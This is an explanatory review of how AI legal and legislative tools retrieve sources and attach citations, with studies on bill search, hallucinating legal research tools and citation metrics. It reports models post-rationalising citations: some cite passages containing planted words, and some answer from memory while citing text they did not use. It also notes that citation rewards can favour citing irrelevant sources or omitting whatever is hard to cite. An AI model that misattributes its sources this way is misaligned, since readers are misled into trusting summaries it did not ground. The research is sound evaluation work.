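| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.8% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

These gains are small compared with the change in rank, perhaps partly because a model can accurately describe an irrelevant passage. The citation then supports the sentence even though the passage was the wrong one to use. Both models are small and old, and another model did the scoring, so the gains could differ for the systems legislatures use now.

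Gaikwad and colleagues tested ranking on bills using 360 questions, a third of which required the system to identify the relevant bills itself. Their system's top 15 passages contained an average of 83.0 percent of the text needed for an answer, compared with 72.9 percent for keyword search and 80.5 percent for a combination of keywords and embeddings. On a separate set of contracts and privacy policies, their system found 99.1 percent.

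Some of the gap between bills and contracts probably reflects how hard it is to find the right bill, but the bill questions also needed more passages, about 15 on average, compared with fewer than two for the contract questions. If a question needs 20 passages, a system that returns 15 can't find more than 75 percent of them. A model wrote the questions, and the test measured only which passages the system found, not how many of the final answers were right.

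The system's repeated searches mattered more than how it combined its rankings. After each search, a model judges whether the passages answer the question and can request another search, up to four in total. Another check compares each sentence of the draft with its cited passages and triggers a search if support is missing. Without the repeated searches, the system found 73.7 percent of the needed text, less than the simpler methods that combine keywords and embeddings. It found 76.5 percent without the check on the draft. Repeated searching roughly doubled calls to the model, from 4.2 to 8.6 per question.

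### References that the search never follows

A search can return the right version of the right section and still miss text the model needs. The scheduling bill refers to section 12(a) of the existing law, so a tool that follows references would fetch that subsection. But it might miss the exemption for seasonal employers in section 12(d), which refers to 12(a) but isn't mentioned there. The tool therefore also has to look for provisions that refer back to the one it found.

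If the exemption is missing from the context, a model may write "The law has no exemption for seasonal employers." *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a similar error. A user asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The search returned passages about the company in 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and the model answered that it had raised no funds that month. The correct response was that the passages didn't contain the answer.

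In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) tested how well search handles chains of references. Their test set, RegOps-Bench, has 231 questions about the rules for government research funding in South Korea. The answers come from a hierarchy of statute, decrees, notices and manual, in which each level fills in details that the one above leaves open. They counted how often the top ten results contained every article an answer required.

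They compared ordinary embedding search with their own system, RefWalk. Legal references follow fixed formulas, so RefWalk's software can extract them without a model and record which article refers to which. After a first search, it adds articles one link away from the best results and re-ranks everything against three phrasings of the question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method found all the required articles:

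| What the question requires | Embedding search | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|
| One article | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| Two or more articles, or a conditional rule | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Mostly articles from several documents | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| A conditional rule that also involves, for example, several documents or a penalty | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Embedding search found the complete set of articles for 38.5 percent of the questions. Adding a re-ranker raised this only to 39.0 percent. A re-ranker can only reorder what the first search found, so it is little help when the missing article uses different vocabulary from the question. Using a re-ranker and also following references raised the figure to 43.3 percent, and the full system reached 45.9 percent.

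The totals probably exaggerate how often a reader would get a bad answer. A model expanded 56 official questions into 231, and fixed rules determined which articles each answer required. For instance, any question involving a penalty required two provisions on settlement and disqualification. An answer that missed one of these could still answer the person's question correctly.

The drop from one article to several is nevertheless large, and it seems to come from the references rather than from legal language itself. On a comparison set of 100 questions drawn from US health privacy rules, where answers seldom depend on chains of references, even keyword search found 94 percent of the required text. A bill that amends other laws is more like the Korean rules. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that searching by similarity is the wrong design for law because splitting and embedding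 discard the official structure of laws. RefWalk uses part of that structure and does better, which is some evidence for the argument, but it still misses at least one required article for more than half the questions.

### A hearing that had not happened

Sometimes the search finds an official page on the right subject, but the page is out of date. According to Google's AI-generated answer in July 2026, a House subcommittee had held a hearing on public access to legislative data the week before. The answer named witnesses and pointed to Congress.gov, the Committee on House Administration and the broadcaster C-SPAN. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer who runs the civic technology company POPVOX, writes in *When Congress Hallucinates* that she looked for the video and found the hearing had never happened. A second AI tool with web access also told her that the hearing had gone ahead.

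The House had canceled votes the day before, and members had left town. At 5:02 that evening, the House Clerk's staff uploaded a notice of postponement to the House's online repository of committee documents, as a PDF behind a "view more" link. On July 7, the committee's website still listed the hearing under its original date. C-SPAN's automated system had already published a program page titled "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies".

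Harris concludes that the AI didn't make anything up and that Congress was hallucinating instead. That is fair about the uncorrected pages, but a page that lists a hearing for July 1 supports only the claim that the committee scheduled one. A tool would need a transcript, a recording or a later report to support the claim that the hearing took place. The C-SPAN title is a harder case, since most readers would take it to mean that the witness had appeared.

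Software could have found the postponement. Harris first wrote that the repository's data file had no web address, but corrected this after Daniel Schuman, a longtime advocate of open committee data, objected. The file has an address that the page doesn't show. The update was also in the Congress.gov API, which gives registered software direct access to the data. General search engines don't use the API, but a tool built for a legislature could check it before summarizing a hearing.

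### Errors that remain when the passage is right

Better retrieval removes some errors. *Legal-R1* (2026) reports a test of 500 questions asking for the exact text of Chinese laws, in which adding search and re-ranking raised the score on 364 questions. Without retrieval, the model recited an old version of a consumer protection article that lacked the clause on personal information. It also gave the content of Article 32 when asked for Article 36 of another law. With the text in its context, it got both right.

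Other errors have little to do with the search. The best-known evidence comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools, two from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis, which had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. They registered the questions in advance, so that they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to fail, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

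LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without a search tool. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and with proper citations. Ask Practical Law AI did so for about 20 percent, mostly because it searched a smaller collection of practice guides and often gave no usable answer.

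Some of these mistakes began with the search. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who doesn't exist, Lexis+ AI found a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther. In other answers, a tool had the right document but misread it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held. It also attributed a defendant's promise to the court that had quoted it. In a hearing summary, the same error would present a witness's opinion as a committee finding.

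LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so these percentages shouldn't be quoted as current error rates. Models have also improved a great deal since. In the Thai study, whose rankings date from November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none, though some small open-weight models still invented more than a third of the sections they cited.

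Three of the newer studies compared answers based on a tool's own search with answers based on the right material:

| Study | What it measured | Tool's own search | Right material supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claims that agree with an expert's answer | 42–49% | 58–63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claims that the documents support | 71–77% | 75–80% |
| Ju and Lee | Cited articles that the answer required | 52% | 82% |
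| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Exam score out of 10, five best models | 7.5–7.8 | 7.6–8.0 |

In the Canadian study, which used 532 questions and three fairly small models, supplying the right court decisions brought the answers much closer to the experts'. Part of that gain is an artifact of the scoring, because a tool could lose points for finding a different but equally relevant case. The share of claims that the documents supported rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The researchers examined 25 unsupported claims that one model made when given the right decisions, and judged 58 percent to be real errors, such as presenting a ruling on one set of facts as a general rule. The rest were reasonable context or conclusions that the documents didn't state.

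The Korean figures are for one model, Qwen3.6-35B. The last column shows its results when it received all the required articles along with closely related ones it didn't need. Its citations improved greatly, but 18 percent still went to the unneeded articles. A model would make the same kind of error on the scheduling bill if it had both versions of section 2 in its context and cited the old one.

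In the Thai study, having to search for the relevant sections barely lowered the strongest models' scores. The five best scored within 0.4 points of what they achieved with the court's own sections, and they lost most of their remaining points in applying the law to the facts. Scores fell more for weaker models, such as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 0.74 points lower when it had to search.

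That result is less reassuring for pending bills, because Claude Fable 5.1 already had most of the information it needed to answer the Thai questions. It scored 7.40 from memory alone and 7.78 with search. It can't have learned a bill that a member introduced last week, or the 35 that a committee put into it yesterday, so for that text it depends entirely on what the search returns.

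## How a model attaches citations to its claims

Suppose the search has found the committee's version of the scheduling bill, which has a threshold of 35 employees, and the summary reads "The bill would cover employers with 35 or more employees [2]". The model may have written the "[2]" along with the sentence, other software may have added it afterwards, or the model may have picked out the words of section 2 first and then written the sentence around them. Each method guarantees something different, but none guarantees that the cited passage supports the claim.

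### Citations written with the sentence

In the simplest method, software numbers the source passages and tells the model to put the number of the supporting passage after each claim. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and it produces a citation such as "[2]" the same way it produces any other text. Software can check that passage 2 exists, which rules out invented sources. But the method doesn't compare the claim with the passage, so the model can cite the wrong passage or misstate the right one.

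This method is quick because it takes one pass, but it depends on how well the model follows the prompt, according to *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to cite. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The model broke this rule in 123 of its 414 answers to questions about web text.

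### Citations added afterwards

A tool can instead let the model finish the summary and then search the bill for the passage closest to each sentence. The citation then always points to real text, but even a false sentence has a closest passage. For the sentence "The bill would cover employers with 25 or more employees", the closest passage in the committee's version is probably still section 2, where the number is 35. The tool therefore needs a separate check that the passage supports the sentence. Some systems instead look for the source in the model's internal signals, such as how much weight it gave each part of the prompt while writing, but this takes extra computation.

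*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On ALCE, a standard test of cited answers, the study's most advanced method for adding citations afterwards included 75 percent of the expected sources, compared with 37 percent for its most advanced method for citing while writing. Two annotators from a university library also judged whether the sources backed every claim in an answer. They found that the sources did so in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of answers with citations added during writing.

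The researchers recommend adding citations after writing for high-stakes work, and citing while writing where precision matters most. The second recommendation rests largely on results from FEVER, a set of factual claims, where citing while writing scored 94 percent for correctness but included only 27 percent of the expected sources. Those figures are hard to reconcile because the correctness score combines precision with recall, and the researchers define recall in almost the same words as the share of expected sources included. A method that includes 27 percent of them shouldn't be able to score 94. Giving the model a search tool made a large difference with either method. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27 to 77 percent.

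### Quotations first

A tool can also have the model select quotations from the bill and then write each sentence of the summary from them. Software can compare each quotation with the official text, character by character, without using a model. If the model changes a number or drops a "not" in a quotation, the match fails. The tool has to clean the text first because PDFs of federal bills have line numbers and split words at the ends of lines.

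Matching a quotation to its source proves only that the words are in the document. Idaho's House Bill 66 contains the words "registered or certified mail" because it strikes them out. A tool could quote them exactly, pass the check and wrongly report that the commission must use registered mail. In a hearing, a witness might say, "Opponents claim that the program wastes money." Quoting only the last four words would be exact but would reverse the witness's position. A quotation from the introduced version of a bill will also match unless the tool compares it with the version under consideration.

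The check also doesn't cover the sentence the model writes from the quotation. A model could quote section 12(a) of the scheduling law exactly and still write "All large employers must give 14 days' notice of schedules", which is wrong because section 12(d) exempts seasonal employers. A reader who sees the quotation may be less likely to look for that exemption.

### Support without reliance

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited passage supports the claim and the model relied on that passage. They call it "post-rationalization" when the model already has an answer and finds a passage to fit it.

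Their experiment, an early one, used Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered ordinary factual questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a document about something else, and asked the question again. The added phrase didn't make that document evidence for the answer, so if the model now cited it for the phrase, the researchers took this as a sign that the model was matching words to an answer it already had.

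The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the researchers had picked it at random. It did so in 55 percent of cases when the first answer had cited the document for something else, and in 57 percent when the search had returned the document as relevant but the model had not cited it.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57%" of citations. The figure measures how easily planted words attract a citation, not how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The researchers planted the original phrase in a relevant document and counted only the second answers that repeated it, which 63 to 70 percent did.

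Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, counted every case whether or not the phrase came back, and compared the results with what the model cited when they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9 percent on web text.

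In some of these cases, the model may have been following its prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages, since the edited cartoon summary did contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and haven't checked the cases by hand. The citation is still bad for the reader, because a fragment at the end of a cartoon summary doesn't support the claim. Similarly, if a bill's statement of purpose mentioned "employers with 35 or more employees", the model could cite that statement instead of section 2.

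### What triggers a citation

These experiments changed the model's input and observed its output. To find out what happens in between, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document might be "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

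The question was the same in both runs, but swapping the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those with the largest effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

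They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't establish that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. If larger models take the same shortcut, the shortcut won't help them distinguish versions of a bill, because the versions contain the same names.

### Remembering last session's bill

Whether a model relied on the text it cites matters when a member reintroduces a bill with changes. If last session's scheduling bill set the threshold at 25 and this session's version sets it at 35, a model could write "25" from memory and cite section 2 of the new bill.

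Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested something similar with general knowledge questions. When a model's answer contained a number that was also in the passages, they replaced the number throughout the passages and asked again. They took the new number as a sign that the model had used the passages, and the original as a sign that it had answered from memory. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

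Six models with up to about 15 billion parameters gave 1.2 to 15.7 percent of their answers from memory rather than from the passages. Within the Qwen family, this share generally rose with model size. The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about the same share as for their answers from the passages.

The results depended on how far the researchers moved the number:

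| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B: from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is partly sensible, since a model should give less weight to a passage that is wrong by a century. The first row is probably the most relevant to bills, because neither 25 nor 35 looks like a mistake.

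Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when it could give the original number without any passages, doing so in 13.2 percent of those cases and 2.9 percent of the rest. The risk should therefore be higher for a reintroduced bill, or for an amendment to a famous law, than for a bill on a new subject. Abbas and colleagues didn't test the much larger models that legislatures can now use, which can recall more laws but may also follow the text more reliably.

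In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the number in the passages but added that it seemed wrong and included the number it recalled from training. This could be useful in a bill summary, where a note that the threshold is 35 but the model recalls 25 would alert a staff member to a possible change between sessions.

These rates are far below 57 percent mainly because the tests differ. Wallat and colleagues checked whether a citation moved to planted words, while Abbas and colleagues checked whether the answer itself came from memory. Abbas and colleagues got higher rates at first because they had left the original numbers in the passages' titles, where the models could read them. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

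### When support is enough

One could reply that readers only need the cited text to support the claim. If section 2 and the summary both give the number as 35, it makes no practical difference whether the model took it from the bill or from its training data. A staff member who knows a law well may also write a sentence first and look up the section afterwards.

This is right if someone checks every citation against the correct version of the bill. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, anyone who opened the passages cited for 1037 would have found a different date. But when the researchers tried several small models trained to judge whether one text supports another, these did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from the others. A competent check of support should have caught these errors, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. Abbas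 and colleagues blame the method, arguing that a model working from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, but in this test the cited passages didn't agree with the answers.

The reply is much weaker if the reader checks only some of the citations. Suppose a model writes a 40-claim summary of a reintroduced bill entirely from memory, and two of the claims are wrong because the new bill changed those provisions. A reader who checks five citations at random has only a 24 percent chance of finding an error. Otherwise, all five citations support their claims, and the reader reasonably but wrongly concludes that the model read the bill carefully.

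Checking citations also won't reveal omissions, such as a new exemption for restaurants that a summary written from memory couldn't include.

### Rewarding accurate citations

Developers can also train models to cite better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so what the model learns depends on what the score rewards. Khan and Bhuyan tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B to search for information, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. The trained models' citations followed planted words about as often as the original model's did, and one model did slightly worse on web text. The test could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected an improvement of seven or more.

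Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, rewarded citations directly. They adapted open-weight Qwen models for Thomson Reuters, mainly for legal, tax and news research. During training, a model judge splits a report into claims and compares each claim with the documents cited in the same paragraph. The reward is the average score of the claims. On the existing scheduling law, the scores would work like this:

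| Result | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1.0 | "Employers with 50 or more employees must give schedules 14 days in advance", citing section 12(a) |
| Partly supported | 0.5 | The same claim with "written schedules", which the section doesn't require |
| Uncited | 0.1 | The first claim with no citation |
| Irrelevant citation | 0.05 | The first claim, citing only the definition of "employee" |
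| Contradicted | 0 | "Seven days in advance", citing section 12(a) |

A claim with no citation, or an irrelevant one, can still get the full score if it follows from other claims that the judge has verified. Separate rewards depend on whether each cited authority exists, whether the written citation and the link lead to the same document, and whether the report avoids citing one source repeatedly.

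These scores strongly encourage citing. A claim scores 0.1 without a citation and 0.05 with an irrelevant one, so adding a citation raises the expected score even if it has only a 6 percent chance of supporting the claim. The reward is also more lenient than a careful reader would be, because the judge looks at all the citations in a paragraph and can give a claim the full score when the supporting passage is attached to a different sentence.

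In the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 47 to 65 percent. Uncited claims fell from 13 to about 1 percent, and claims with irrelevant citations fell from 19 to 14 percent. The share of claims that contradicted their cited documents rose to 9 percent partway through, then returned to about its starting level. These figures come from the training reward itself, so some of the improvement may reflect what the judge accepts rather than better citations.

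A separate test of long research reports, including 53 legal questions, gives a less impressive picture. It scored how well the cited sources supported the claims, from 0 to 1. Before the legal training, the team had altered each Qwen model to change how it handles politically contested topics, and this had lowered its score:

| Legal research reports | Original Qwen model | After the change in values | Finished Thomson model |
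|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Small | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The large model recovered most of what it had lost, while the small one ended slightly above where it began. The legal training also included other kinds of feedback and further training on legal texts, so neither recovery can be attributed to the citation rewards alone.

The reward measures only whether the cited passage supports the claim, so a model that remembers the threshold and cites a passage containing the same number gets the full score, even if it didn't rely on that passage. If it remembers 25 and cites a passage containing 35, it gets nothing, so the reward does discourage the most harmful version of the error. To train models to rely on the passages they cite, Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalizing the model when its citation follows them, but they haven't tried this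 yet.

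## How to measure whether a citation supports a claim

To measure citation faithfulness, researchers usually split a summary into claims, pair each claim with the passages it cites, judge whether those passages support it, and combine the verdicts into a score. Their choices can change the score a great deal. For example, *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) gave the same GPT-3.5 answers a citation precision of 40 percent under a widely used definition and 72 percent under a revised one.

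### Splitting the summary

A single verdict on a sentence can hide an error in one of its claims, so researchers often have a model split each sentence into separate claims first. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may" or "must", because losing one can change a claim's meaning. The model doesn't receive the source text at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.

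Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "It takes effect in January" could refer to a whole bill or one section, so the split version should name the bill or section.

If a sentence makes two claims and ends with one citation, it can be unclear whether the citation is meant for both claims or only the last. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, judged whole sentences rather than individual claims, because linguistics has no clear definition of a claim.

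### The "according to" test

The usual standard for human annotators is Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement as attributable to a passage if a generic hearer would agree with the sentence "According to the passage, [statement]." Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and only then whether the passage supports it. They don't judge whether the passage is true.

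The test permits simple inferences. In one example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. It doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can work it out and would agree that, according to the passage, he was 25.

With bills, judgments about whether a citation supports a claim can depend on who is judging. Suppose the claim is that a bill provides $50 million, and the cited passage reads "There is authorized to be appropriated $50,000,000." Many people would agree that the passage supports the claim. A budget analyst would not, because authorizing an appropriation does not itself provide the money. Annotators who test bill summaries therefore need to know how to read bills.

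### Entailment models and model judges

Human annotation is slow. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each answer with citations. Many tests now use an entailment model instead, a fairly small model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. Others use a model judge, a general language model given the claim, the passages and written instructions. A model judge costs more to run, but it can apply finer categories than yes or no and give reasons for its verdict.

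Yu and colleagues designed their system for long sources. It compares each claim with short, overlapping passages of the source and then with the whole source, and labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. In their example, the claim is that new users who have verified their identity can extend a free trial by seven days. One sentence of the company's policy limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives the length. No short passage contains all three sentences, so the claim looks baseless until the judge reads the whole policy. Similarly, a judge that read a bill one section at a time could wrongly reject a claim that correctly combined a rule with an exception from another section.

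The instructions given to a model judge matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labeled 900 responses to general questions as factually correct or not, then compared seven model judges with these labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model wrote the responses, when it was asked whether a short reference answer supported each response. Its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78 when it was asked whether each response was factually correct. When judging support, it had flagged true details that the reference answer didn't mention.

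A judge told to check whether the claims in a cited summary are true will approve a true claim that has the wrong citation. Its instructions must tell it to assess each claim using only the cited passages.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. Liu and colleagues measured both in an audit of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). They put 1,450 queries to each engine in early 2023, and 34 annotators checked the answers. On average, recall was 51.5 percent and precision was 74.5 percent.

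The engines' recall ranged from 11.1 percent for YouChat to 68.7 percent for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5 percent, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it often copied text from pages that didn't answer the question. The percentages are too old to describe current products, but researchers still use the two measures.

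Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated them in the ALCE benchmark. It uses passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and the web, and an entailment model called TRUE takes the place of the annotators. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model finds that the passages P entail the statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s with a set of citations C:

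- The recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c doesn't support the statement alone, and the other citations support it without c.
- The precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

A summary's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

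To see how this works, suppose the committee's version of the scheduling bill has a few more sections. Section 2 still changes the threshold in section 12(a) of the existing law from 50 employees to 35. Section 3 sets fines for late schedules, section 4 spends the fines on job training, and section 5 gives the effective date. A model summarizes the bill in five sentences with six citations:

| | Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
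|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Employers would owe $500 for each late schedule. | Bill, section 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | The law requires the employers it covers to give schedules 14 days in advance. | Law, section 12; bill, section 5 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| C | The bill would lower the threshold in the scheduling law, which exempts seasonal employers, from 50 employees to 35. | Bill, section 2; law, section 12 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
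| D | The bill would take effect on January 1, 2028. | Bill, section 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | The fines would pay for job training. | None | 0 | – |

Citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 percent.

Section 12 of the law supports sentence B on its own, so the citation to the effective date is irrelevant. Sentence C needs both of its citations, because section 2 of the bill contains only the two numbers and section 12 of the law contains only the current rule. All five sentences are true, but D loses points because it cites the section on job training instead of section 5, and E loses points because it cites nothing.

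Gao and colleagues compared these automatic verdicts with human ones and found a kappa of 0.70 for recall but only 0.53 for precision. One reason for the lower agreement on precision is that the entailment model can't detect partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related flaw in which a citation that supports only one of a sentence's claims counts as irrelevant if another citation supports the whole sentence. If sentence C also had a citation to section 12(d) alone, right after "seasonal employers", precision would fall to 4/7, even though that section is the quickest place for a reader to check the exemption.

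### What the scores leave out

If sentence C omitted the words "which exempts seasonal employers", it would still need both of its citations, and they would still support it. Recall would stay at 3/5 and precision at 4/6, although the summary would now mislead seasonal employers.

Other deletions improve the scores. Deleting sentences D and E would raise recall to 3/3 and precision to 4/5, but the reader would no longer learn when the bill takes effect or where the fines go. A developer who tuned a tool to these scores alone could end up with one that omits whatever is hard to cite.

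To detect omissions, an evaluator has to start from the source. In *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), models list a document's key facts, and annotators confirm which are accurate and important. The score is the share of confirmed facts that a reader can infer from the summary. For the scheduling bill, the list might contain the threshold, the exemption, the fines, the job training and the effective date. Deleting the exemption from a summary that covers all five would lower its score from 5/5 to 4/5.

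This works only if the exemption is on the list of key facts. The annotators rejected 164 of the 2,673 facts that the models proposed, but they weren't asked to add facts that the models had missed. They also agreed less when matching key facts to summary sentences for government reports (0.43 on a scale similar to kappa) and meetings (0.56) than for lifestyle articles (0.80).

All of these scores also weight every error equally. Suppose two summaries of a bill each contain 20 claims, and citations support 19 of them. One summary gives the wrong date for a committee vote. The other reports that the bill repeals an exemption when the bill keeps it. Both have 95 percent recall, but only the second would cause a business to prepare for a duty it doesn't have.

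A system that gets 95 percent of claims right can still make an error in most of its summaries. If each claim had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, only about 36 percent of 20-claim summaries would be free of errors. For a legislator who reads one summary before a vote, the share of summaries with a serious error is more useful than the share of claims with any error.

### Word overlap

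Older tests of summaries often use ROUGE, a family of scores based on the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Section 12(d) of the scheduling law reads "Subsection (a) does not apply to a seasonal employer." A summary that dropped the word "not" would state the opposite, but it would score 0.94 out of 1 because the other eight words are still in order. The accurate sentence "Businesses that operate for part of the year are exempt from the notice rule" would score 0 because it shares no words with the provision.

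Valjakka and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L on their 900 answers by comparing each with a reference answer. Even after they tuned the cutoff separately for each model that wrote answers, ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 answers that the human annotator labeled as hallucinated.

Word overlap does better when unsupported statements are about something the source never mentions, since they tend to use different vocabulary. The errors that matter most in bill summaries often involve a single number or a word such as "may", and word overlap is nearly useless for detecting these.

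### Measures that fail on new material

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests whether a measure that works on one dataset also works on others. It compares eight automatic measures on statements that people had labeled as supported or not. The table shows four of the measures on five of the datasets. Each figure is the probability that the measure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen supported statement than to a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, and MiniCheck is a model built to check statements against documents.

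| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engine answers) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| VitaminC (short edited claims) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

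The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but little better than guessing on LFQA. The cause isn't clear. Another entailment model reached 0.72 on LFQA, so not all of them do equally badly there. The first model scored 0.80 on a separate set of long answers that cited short quotations, so long answers alone don't explain its LFQA result. Long evidence may, since the LFQA passages ran to about 320 words each. If so, the model could also do poorly on bills, where a cited section can be much longer.

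VitaminC is probably the closest of the five to a bill with amendments, because its claims are short and edited. Word overlap and BERTScore did poorly on it, while the entailment model and MiniCheck did fairly well.

Choosing a measure by its past average didn't solve the problem. The researchers picked the measure with the best average on three of the first four datasets in the table and applied it to the fourth. Over the four combinations, the chosen measure scored an average of 0.17 below the best measure for the held-out dataset. Using MiniCheck every time would have reduced that gap to 0.04. Someone who wants to score bill summaries should therefore first test the measure on bill summaries that people have labeled.

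Claude Opus 4.8, used as a model judge, was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the same four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and failed to return a usable score for 15 percent of the statements. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labeled 160 statements, their kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

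### Errors in the human labels

When an automated judge disagrees with human annotators, the annotators are sometimes wrong. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of AI answers with labels marking unsupported text. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Two of the RT4CHART researchers then relabeled 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels had marked. Under the original labels, a judge that correctly flagged one of the missed errors would have been penalized for a false alarm.

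In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels on 1,749 examples from 14 tests. Each label recorded whether a document supported a statement. Four models evaluated the examples, and the researchers reexamined 344 in which a model's answer differed from the label and its reasons were plausible. They found that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous, together about 16 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, because they didn't reexamine examples where the models' answers matched the label. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

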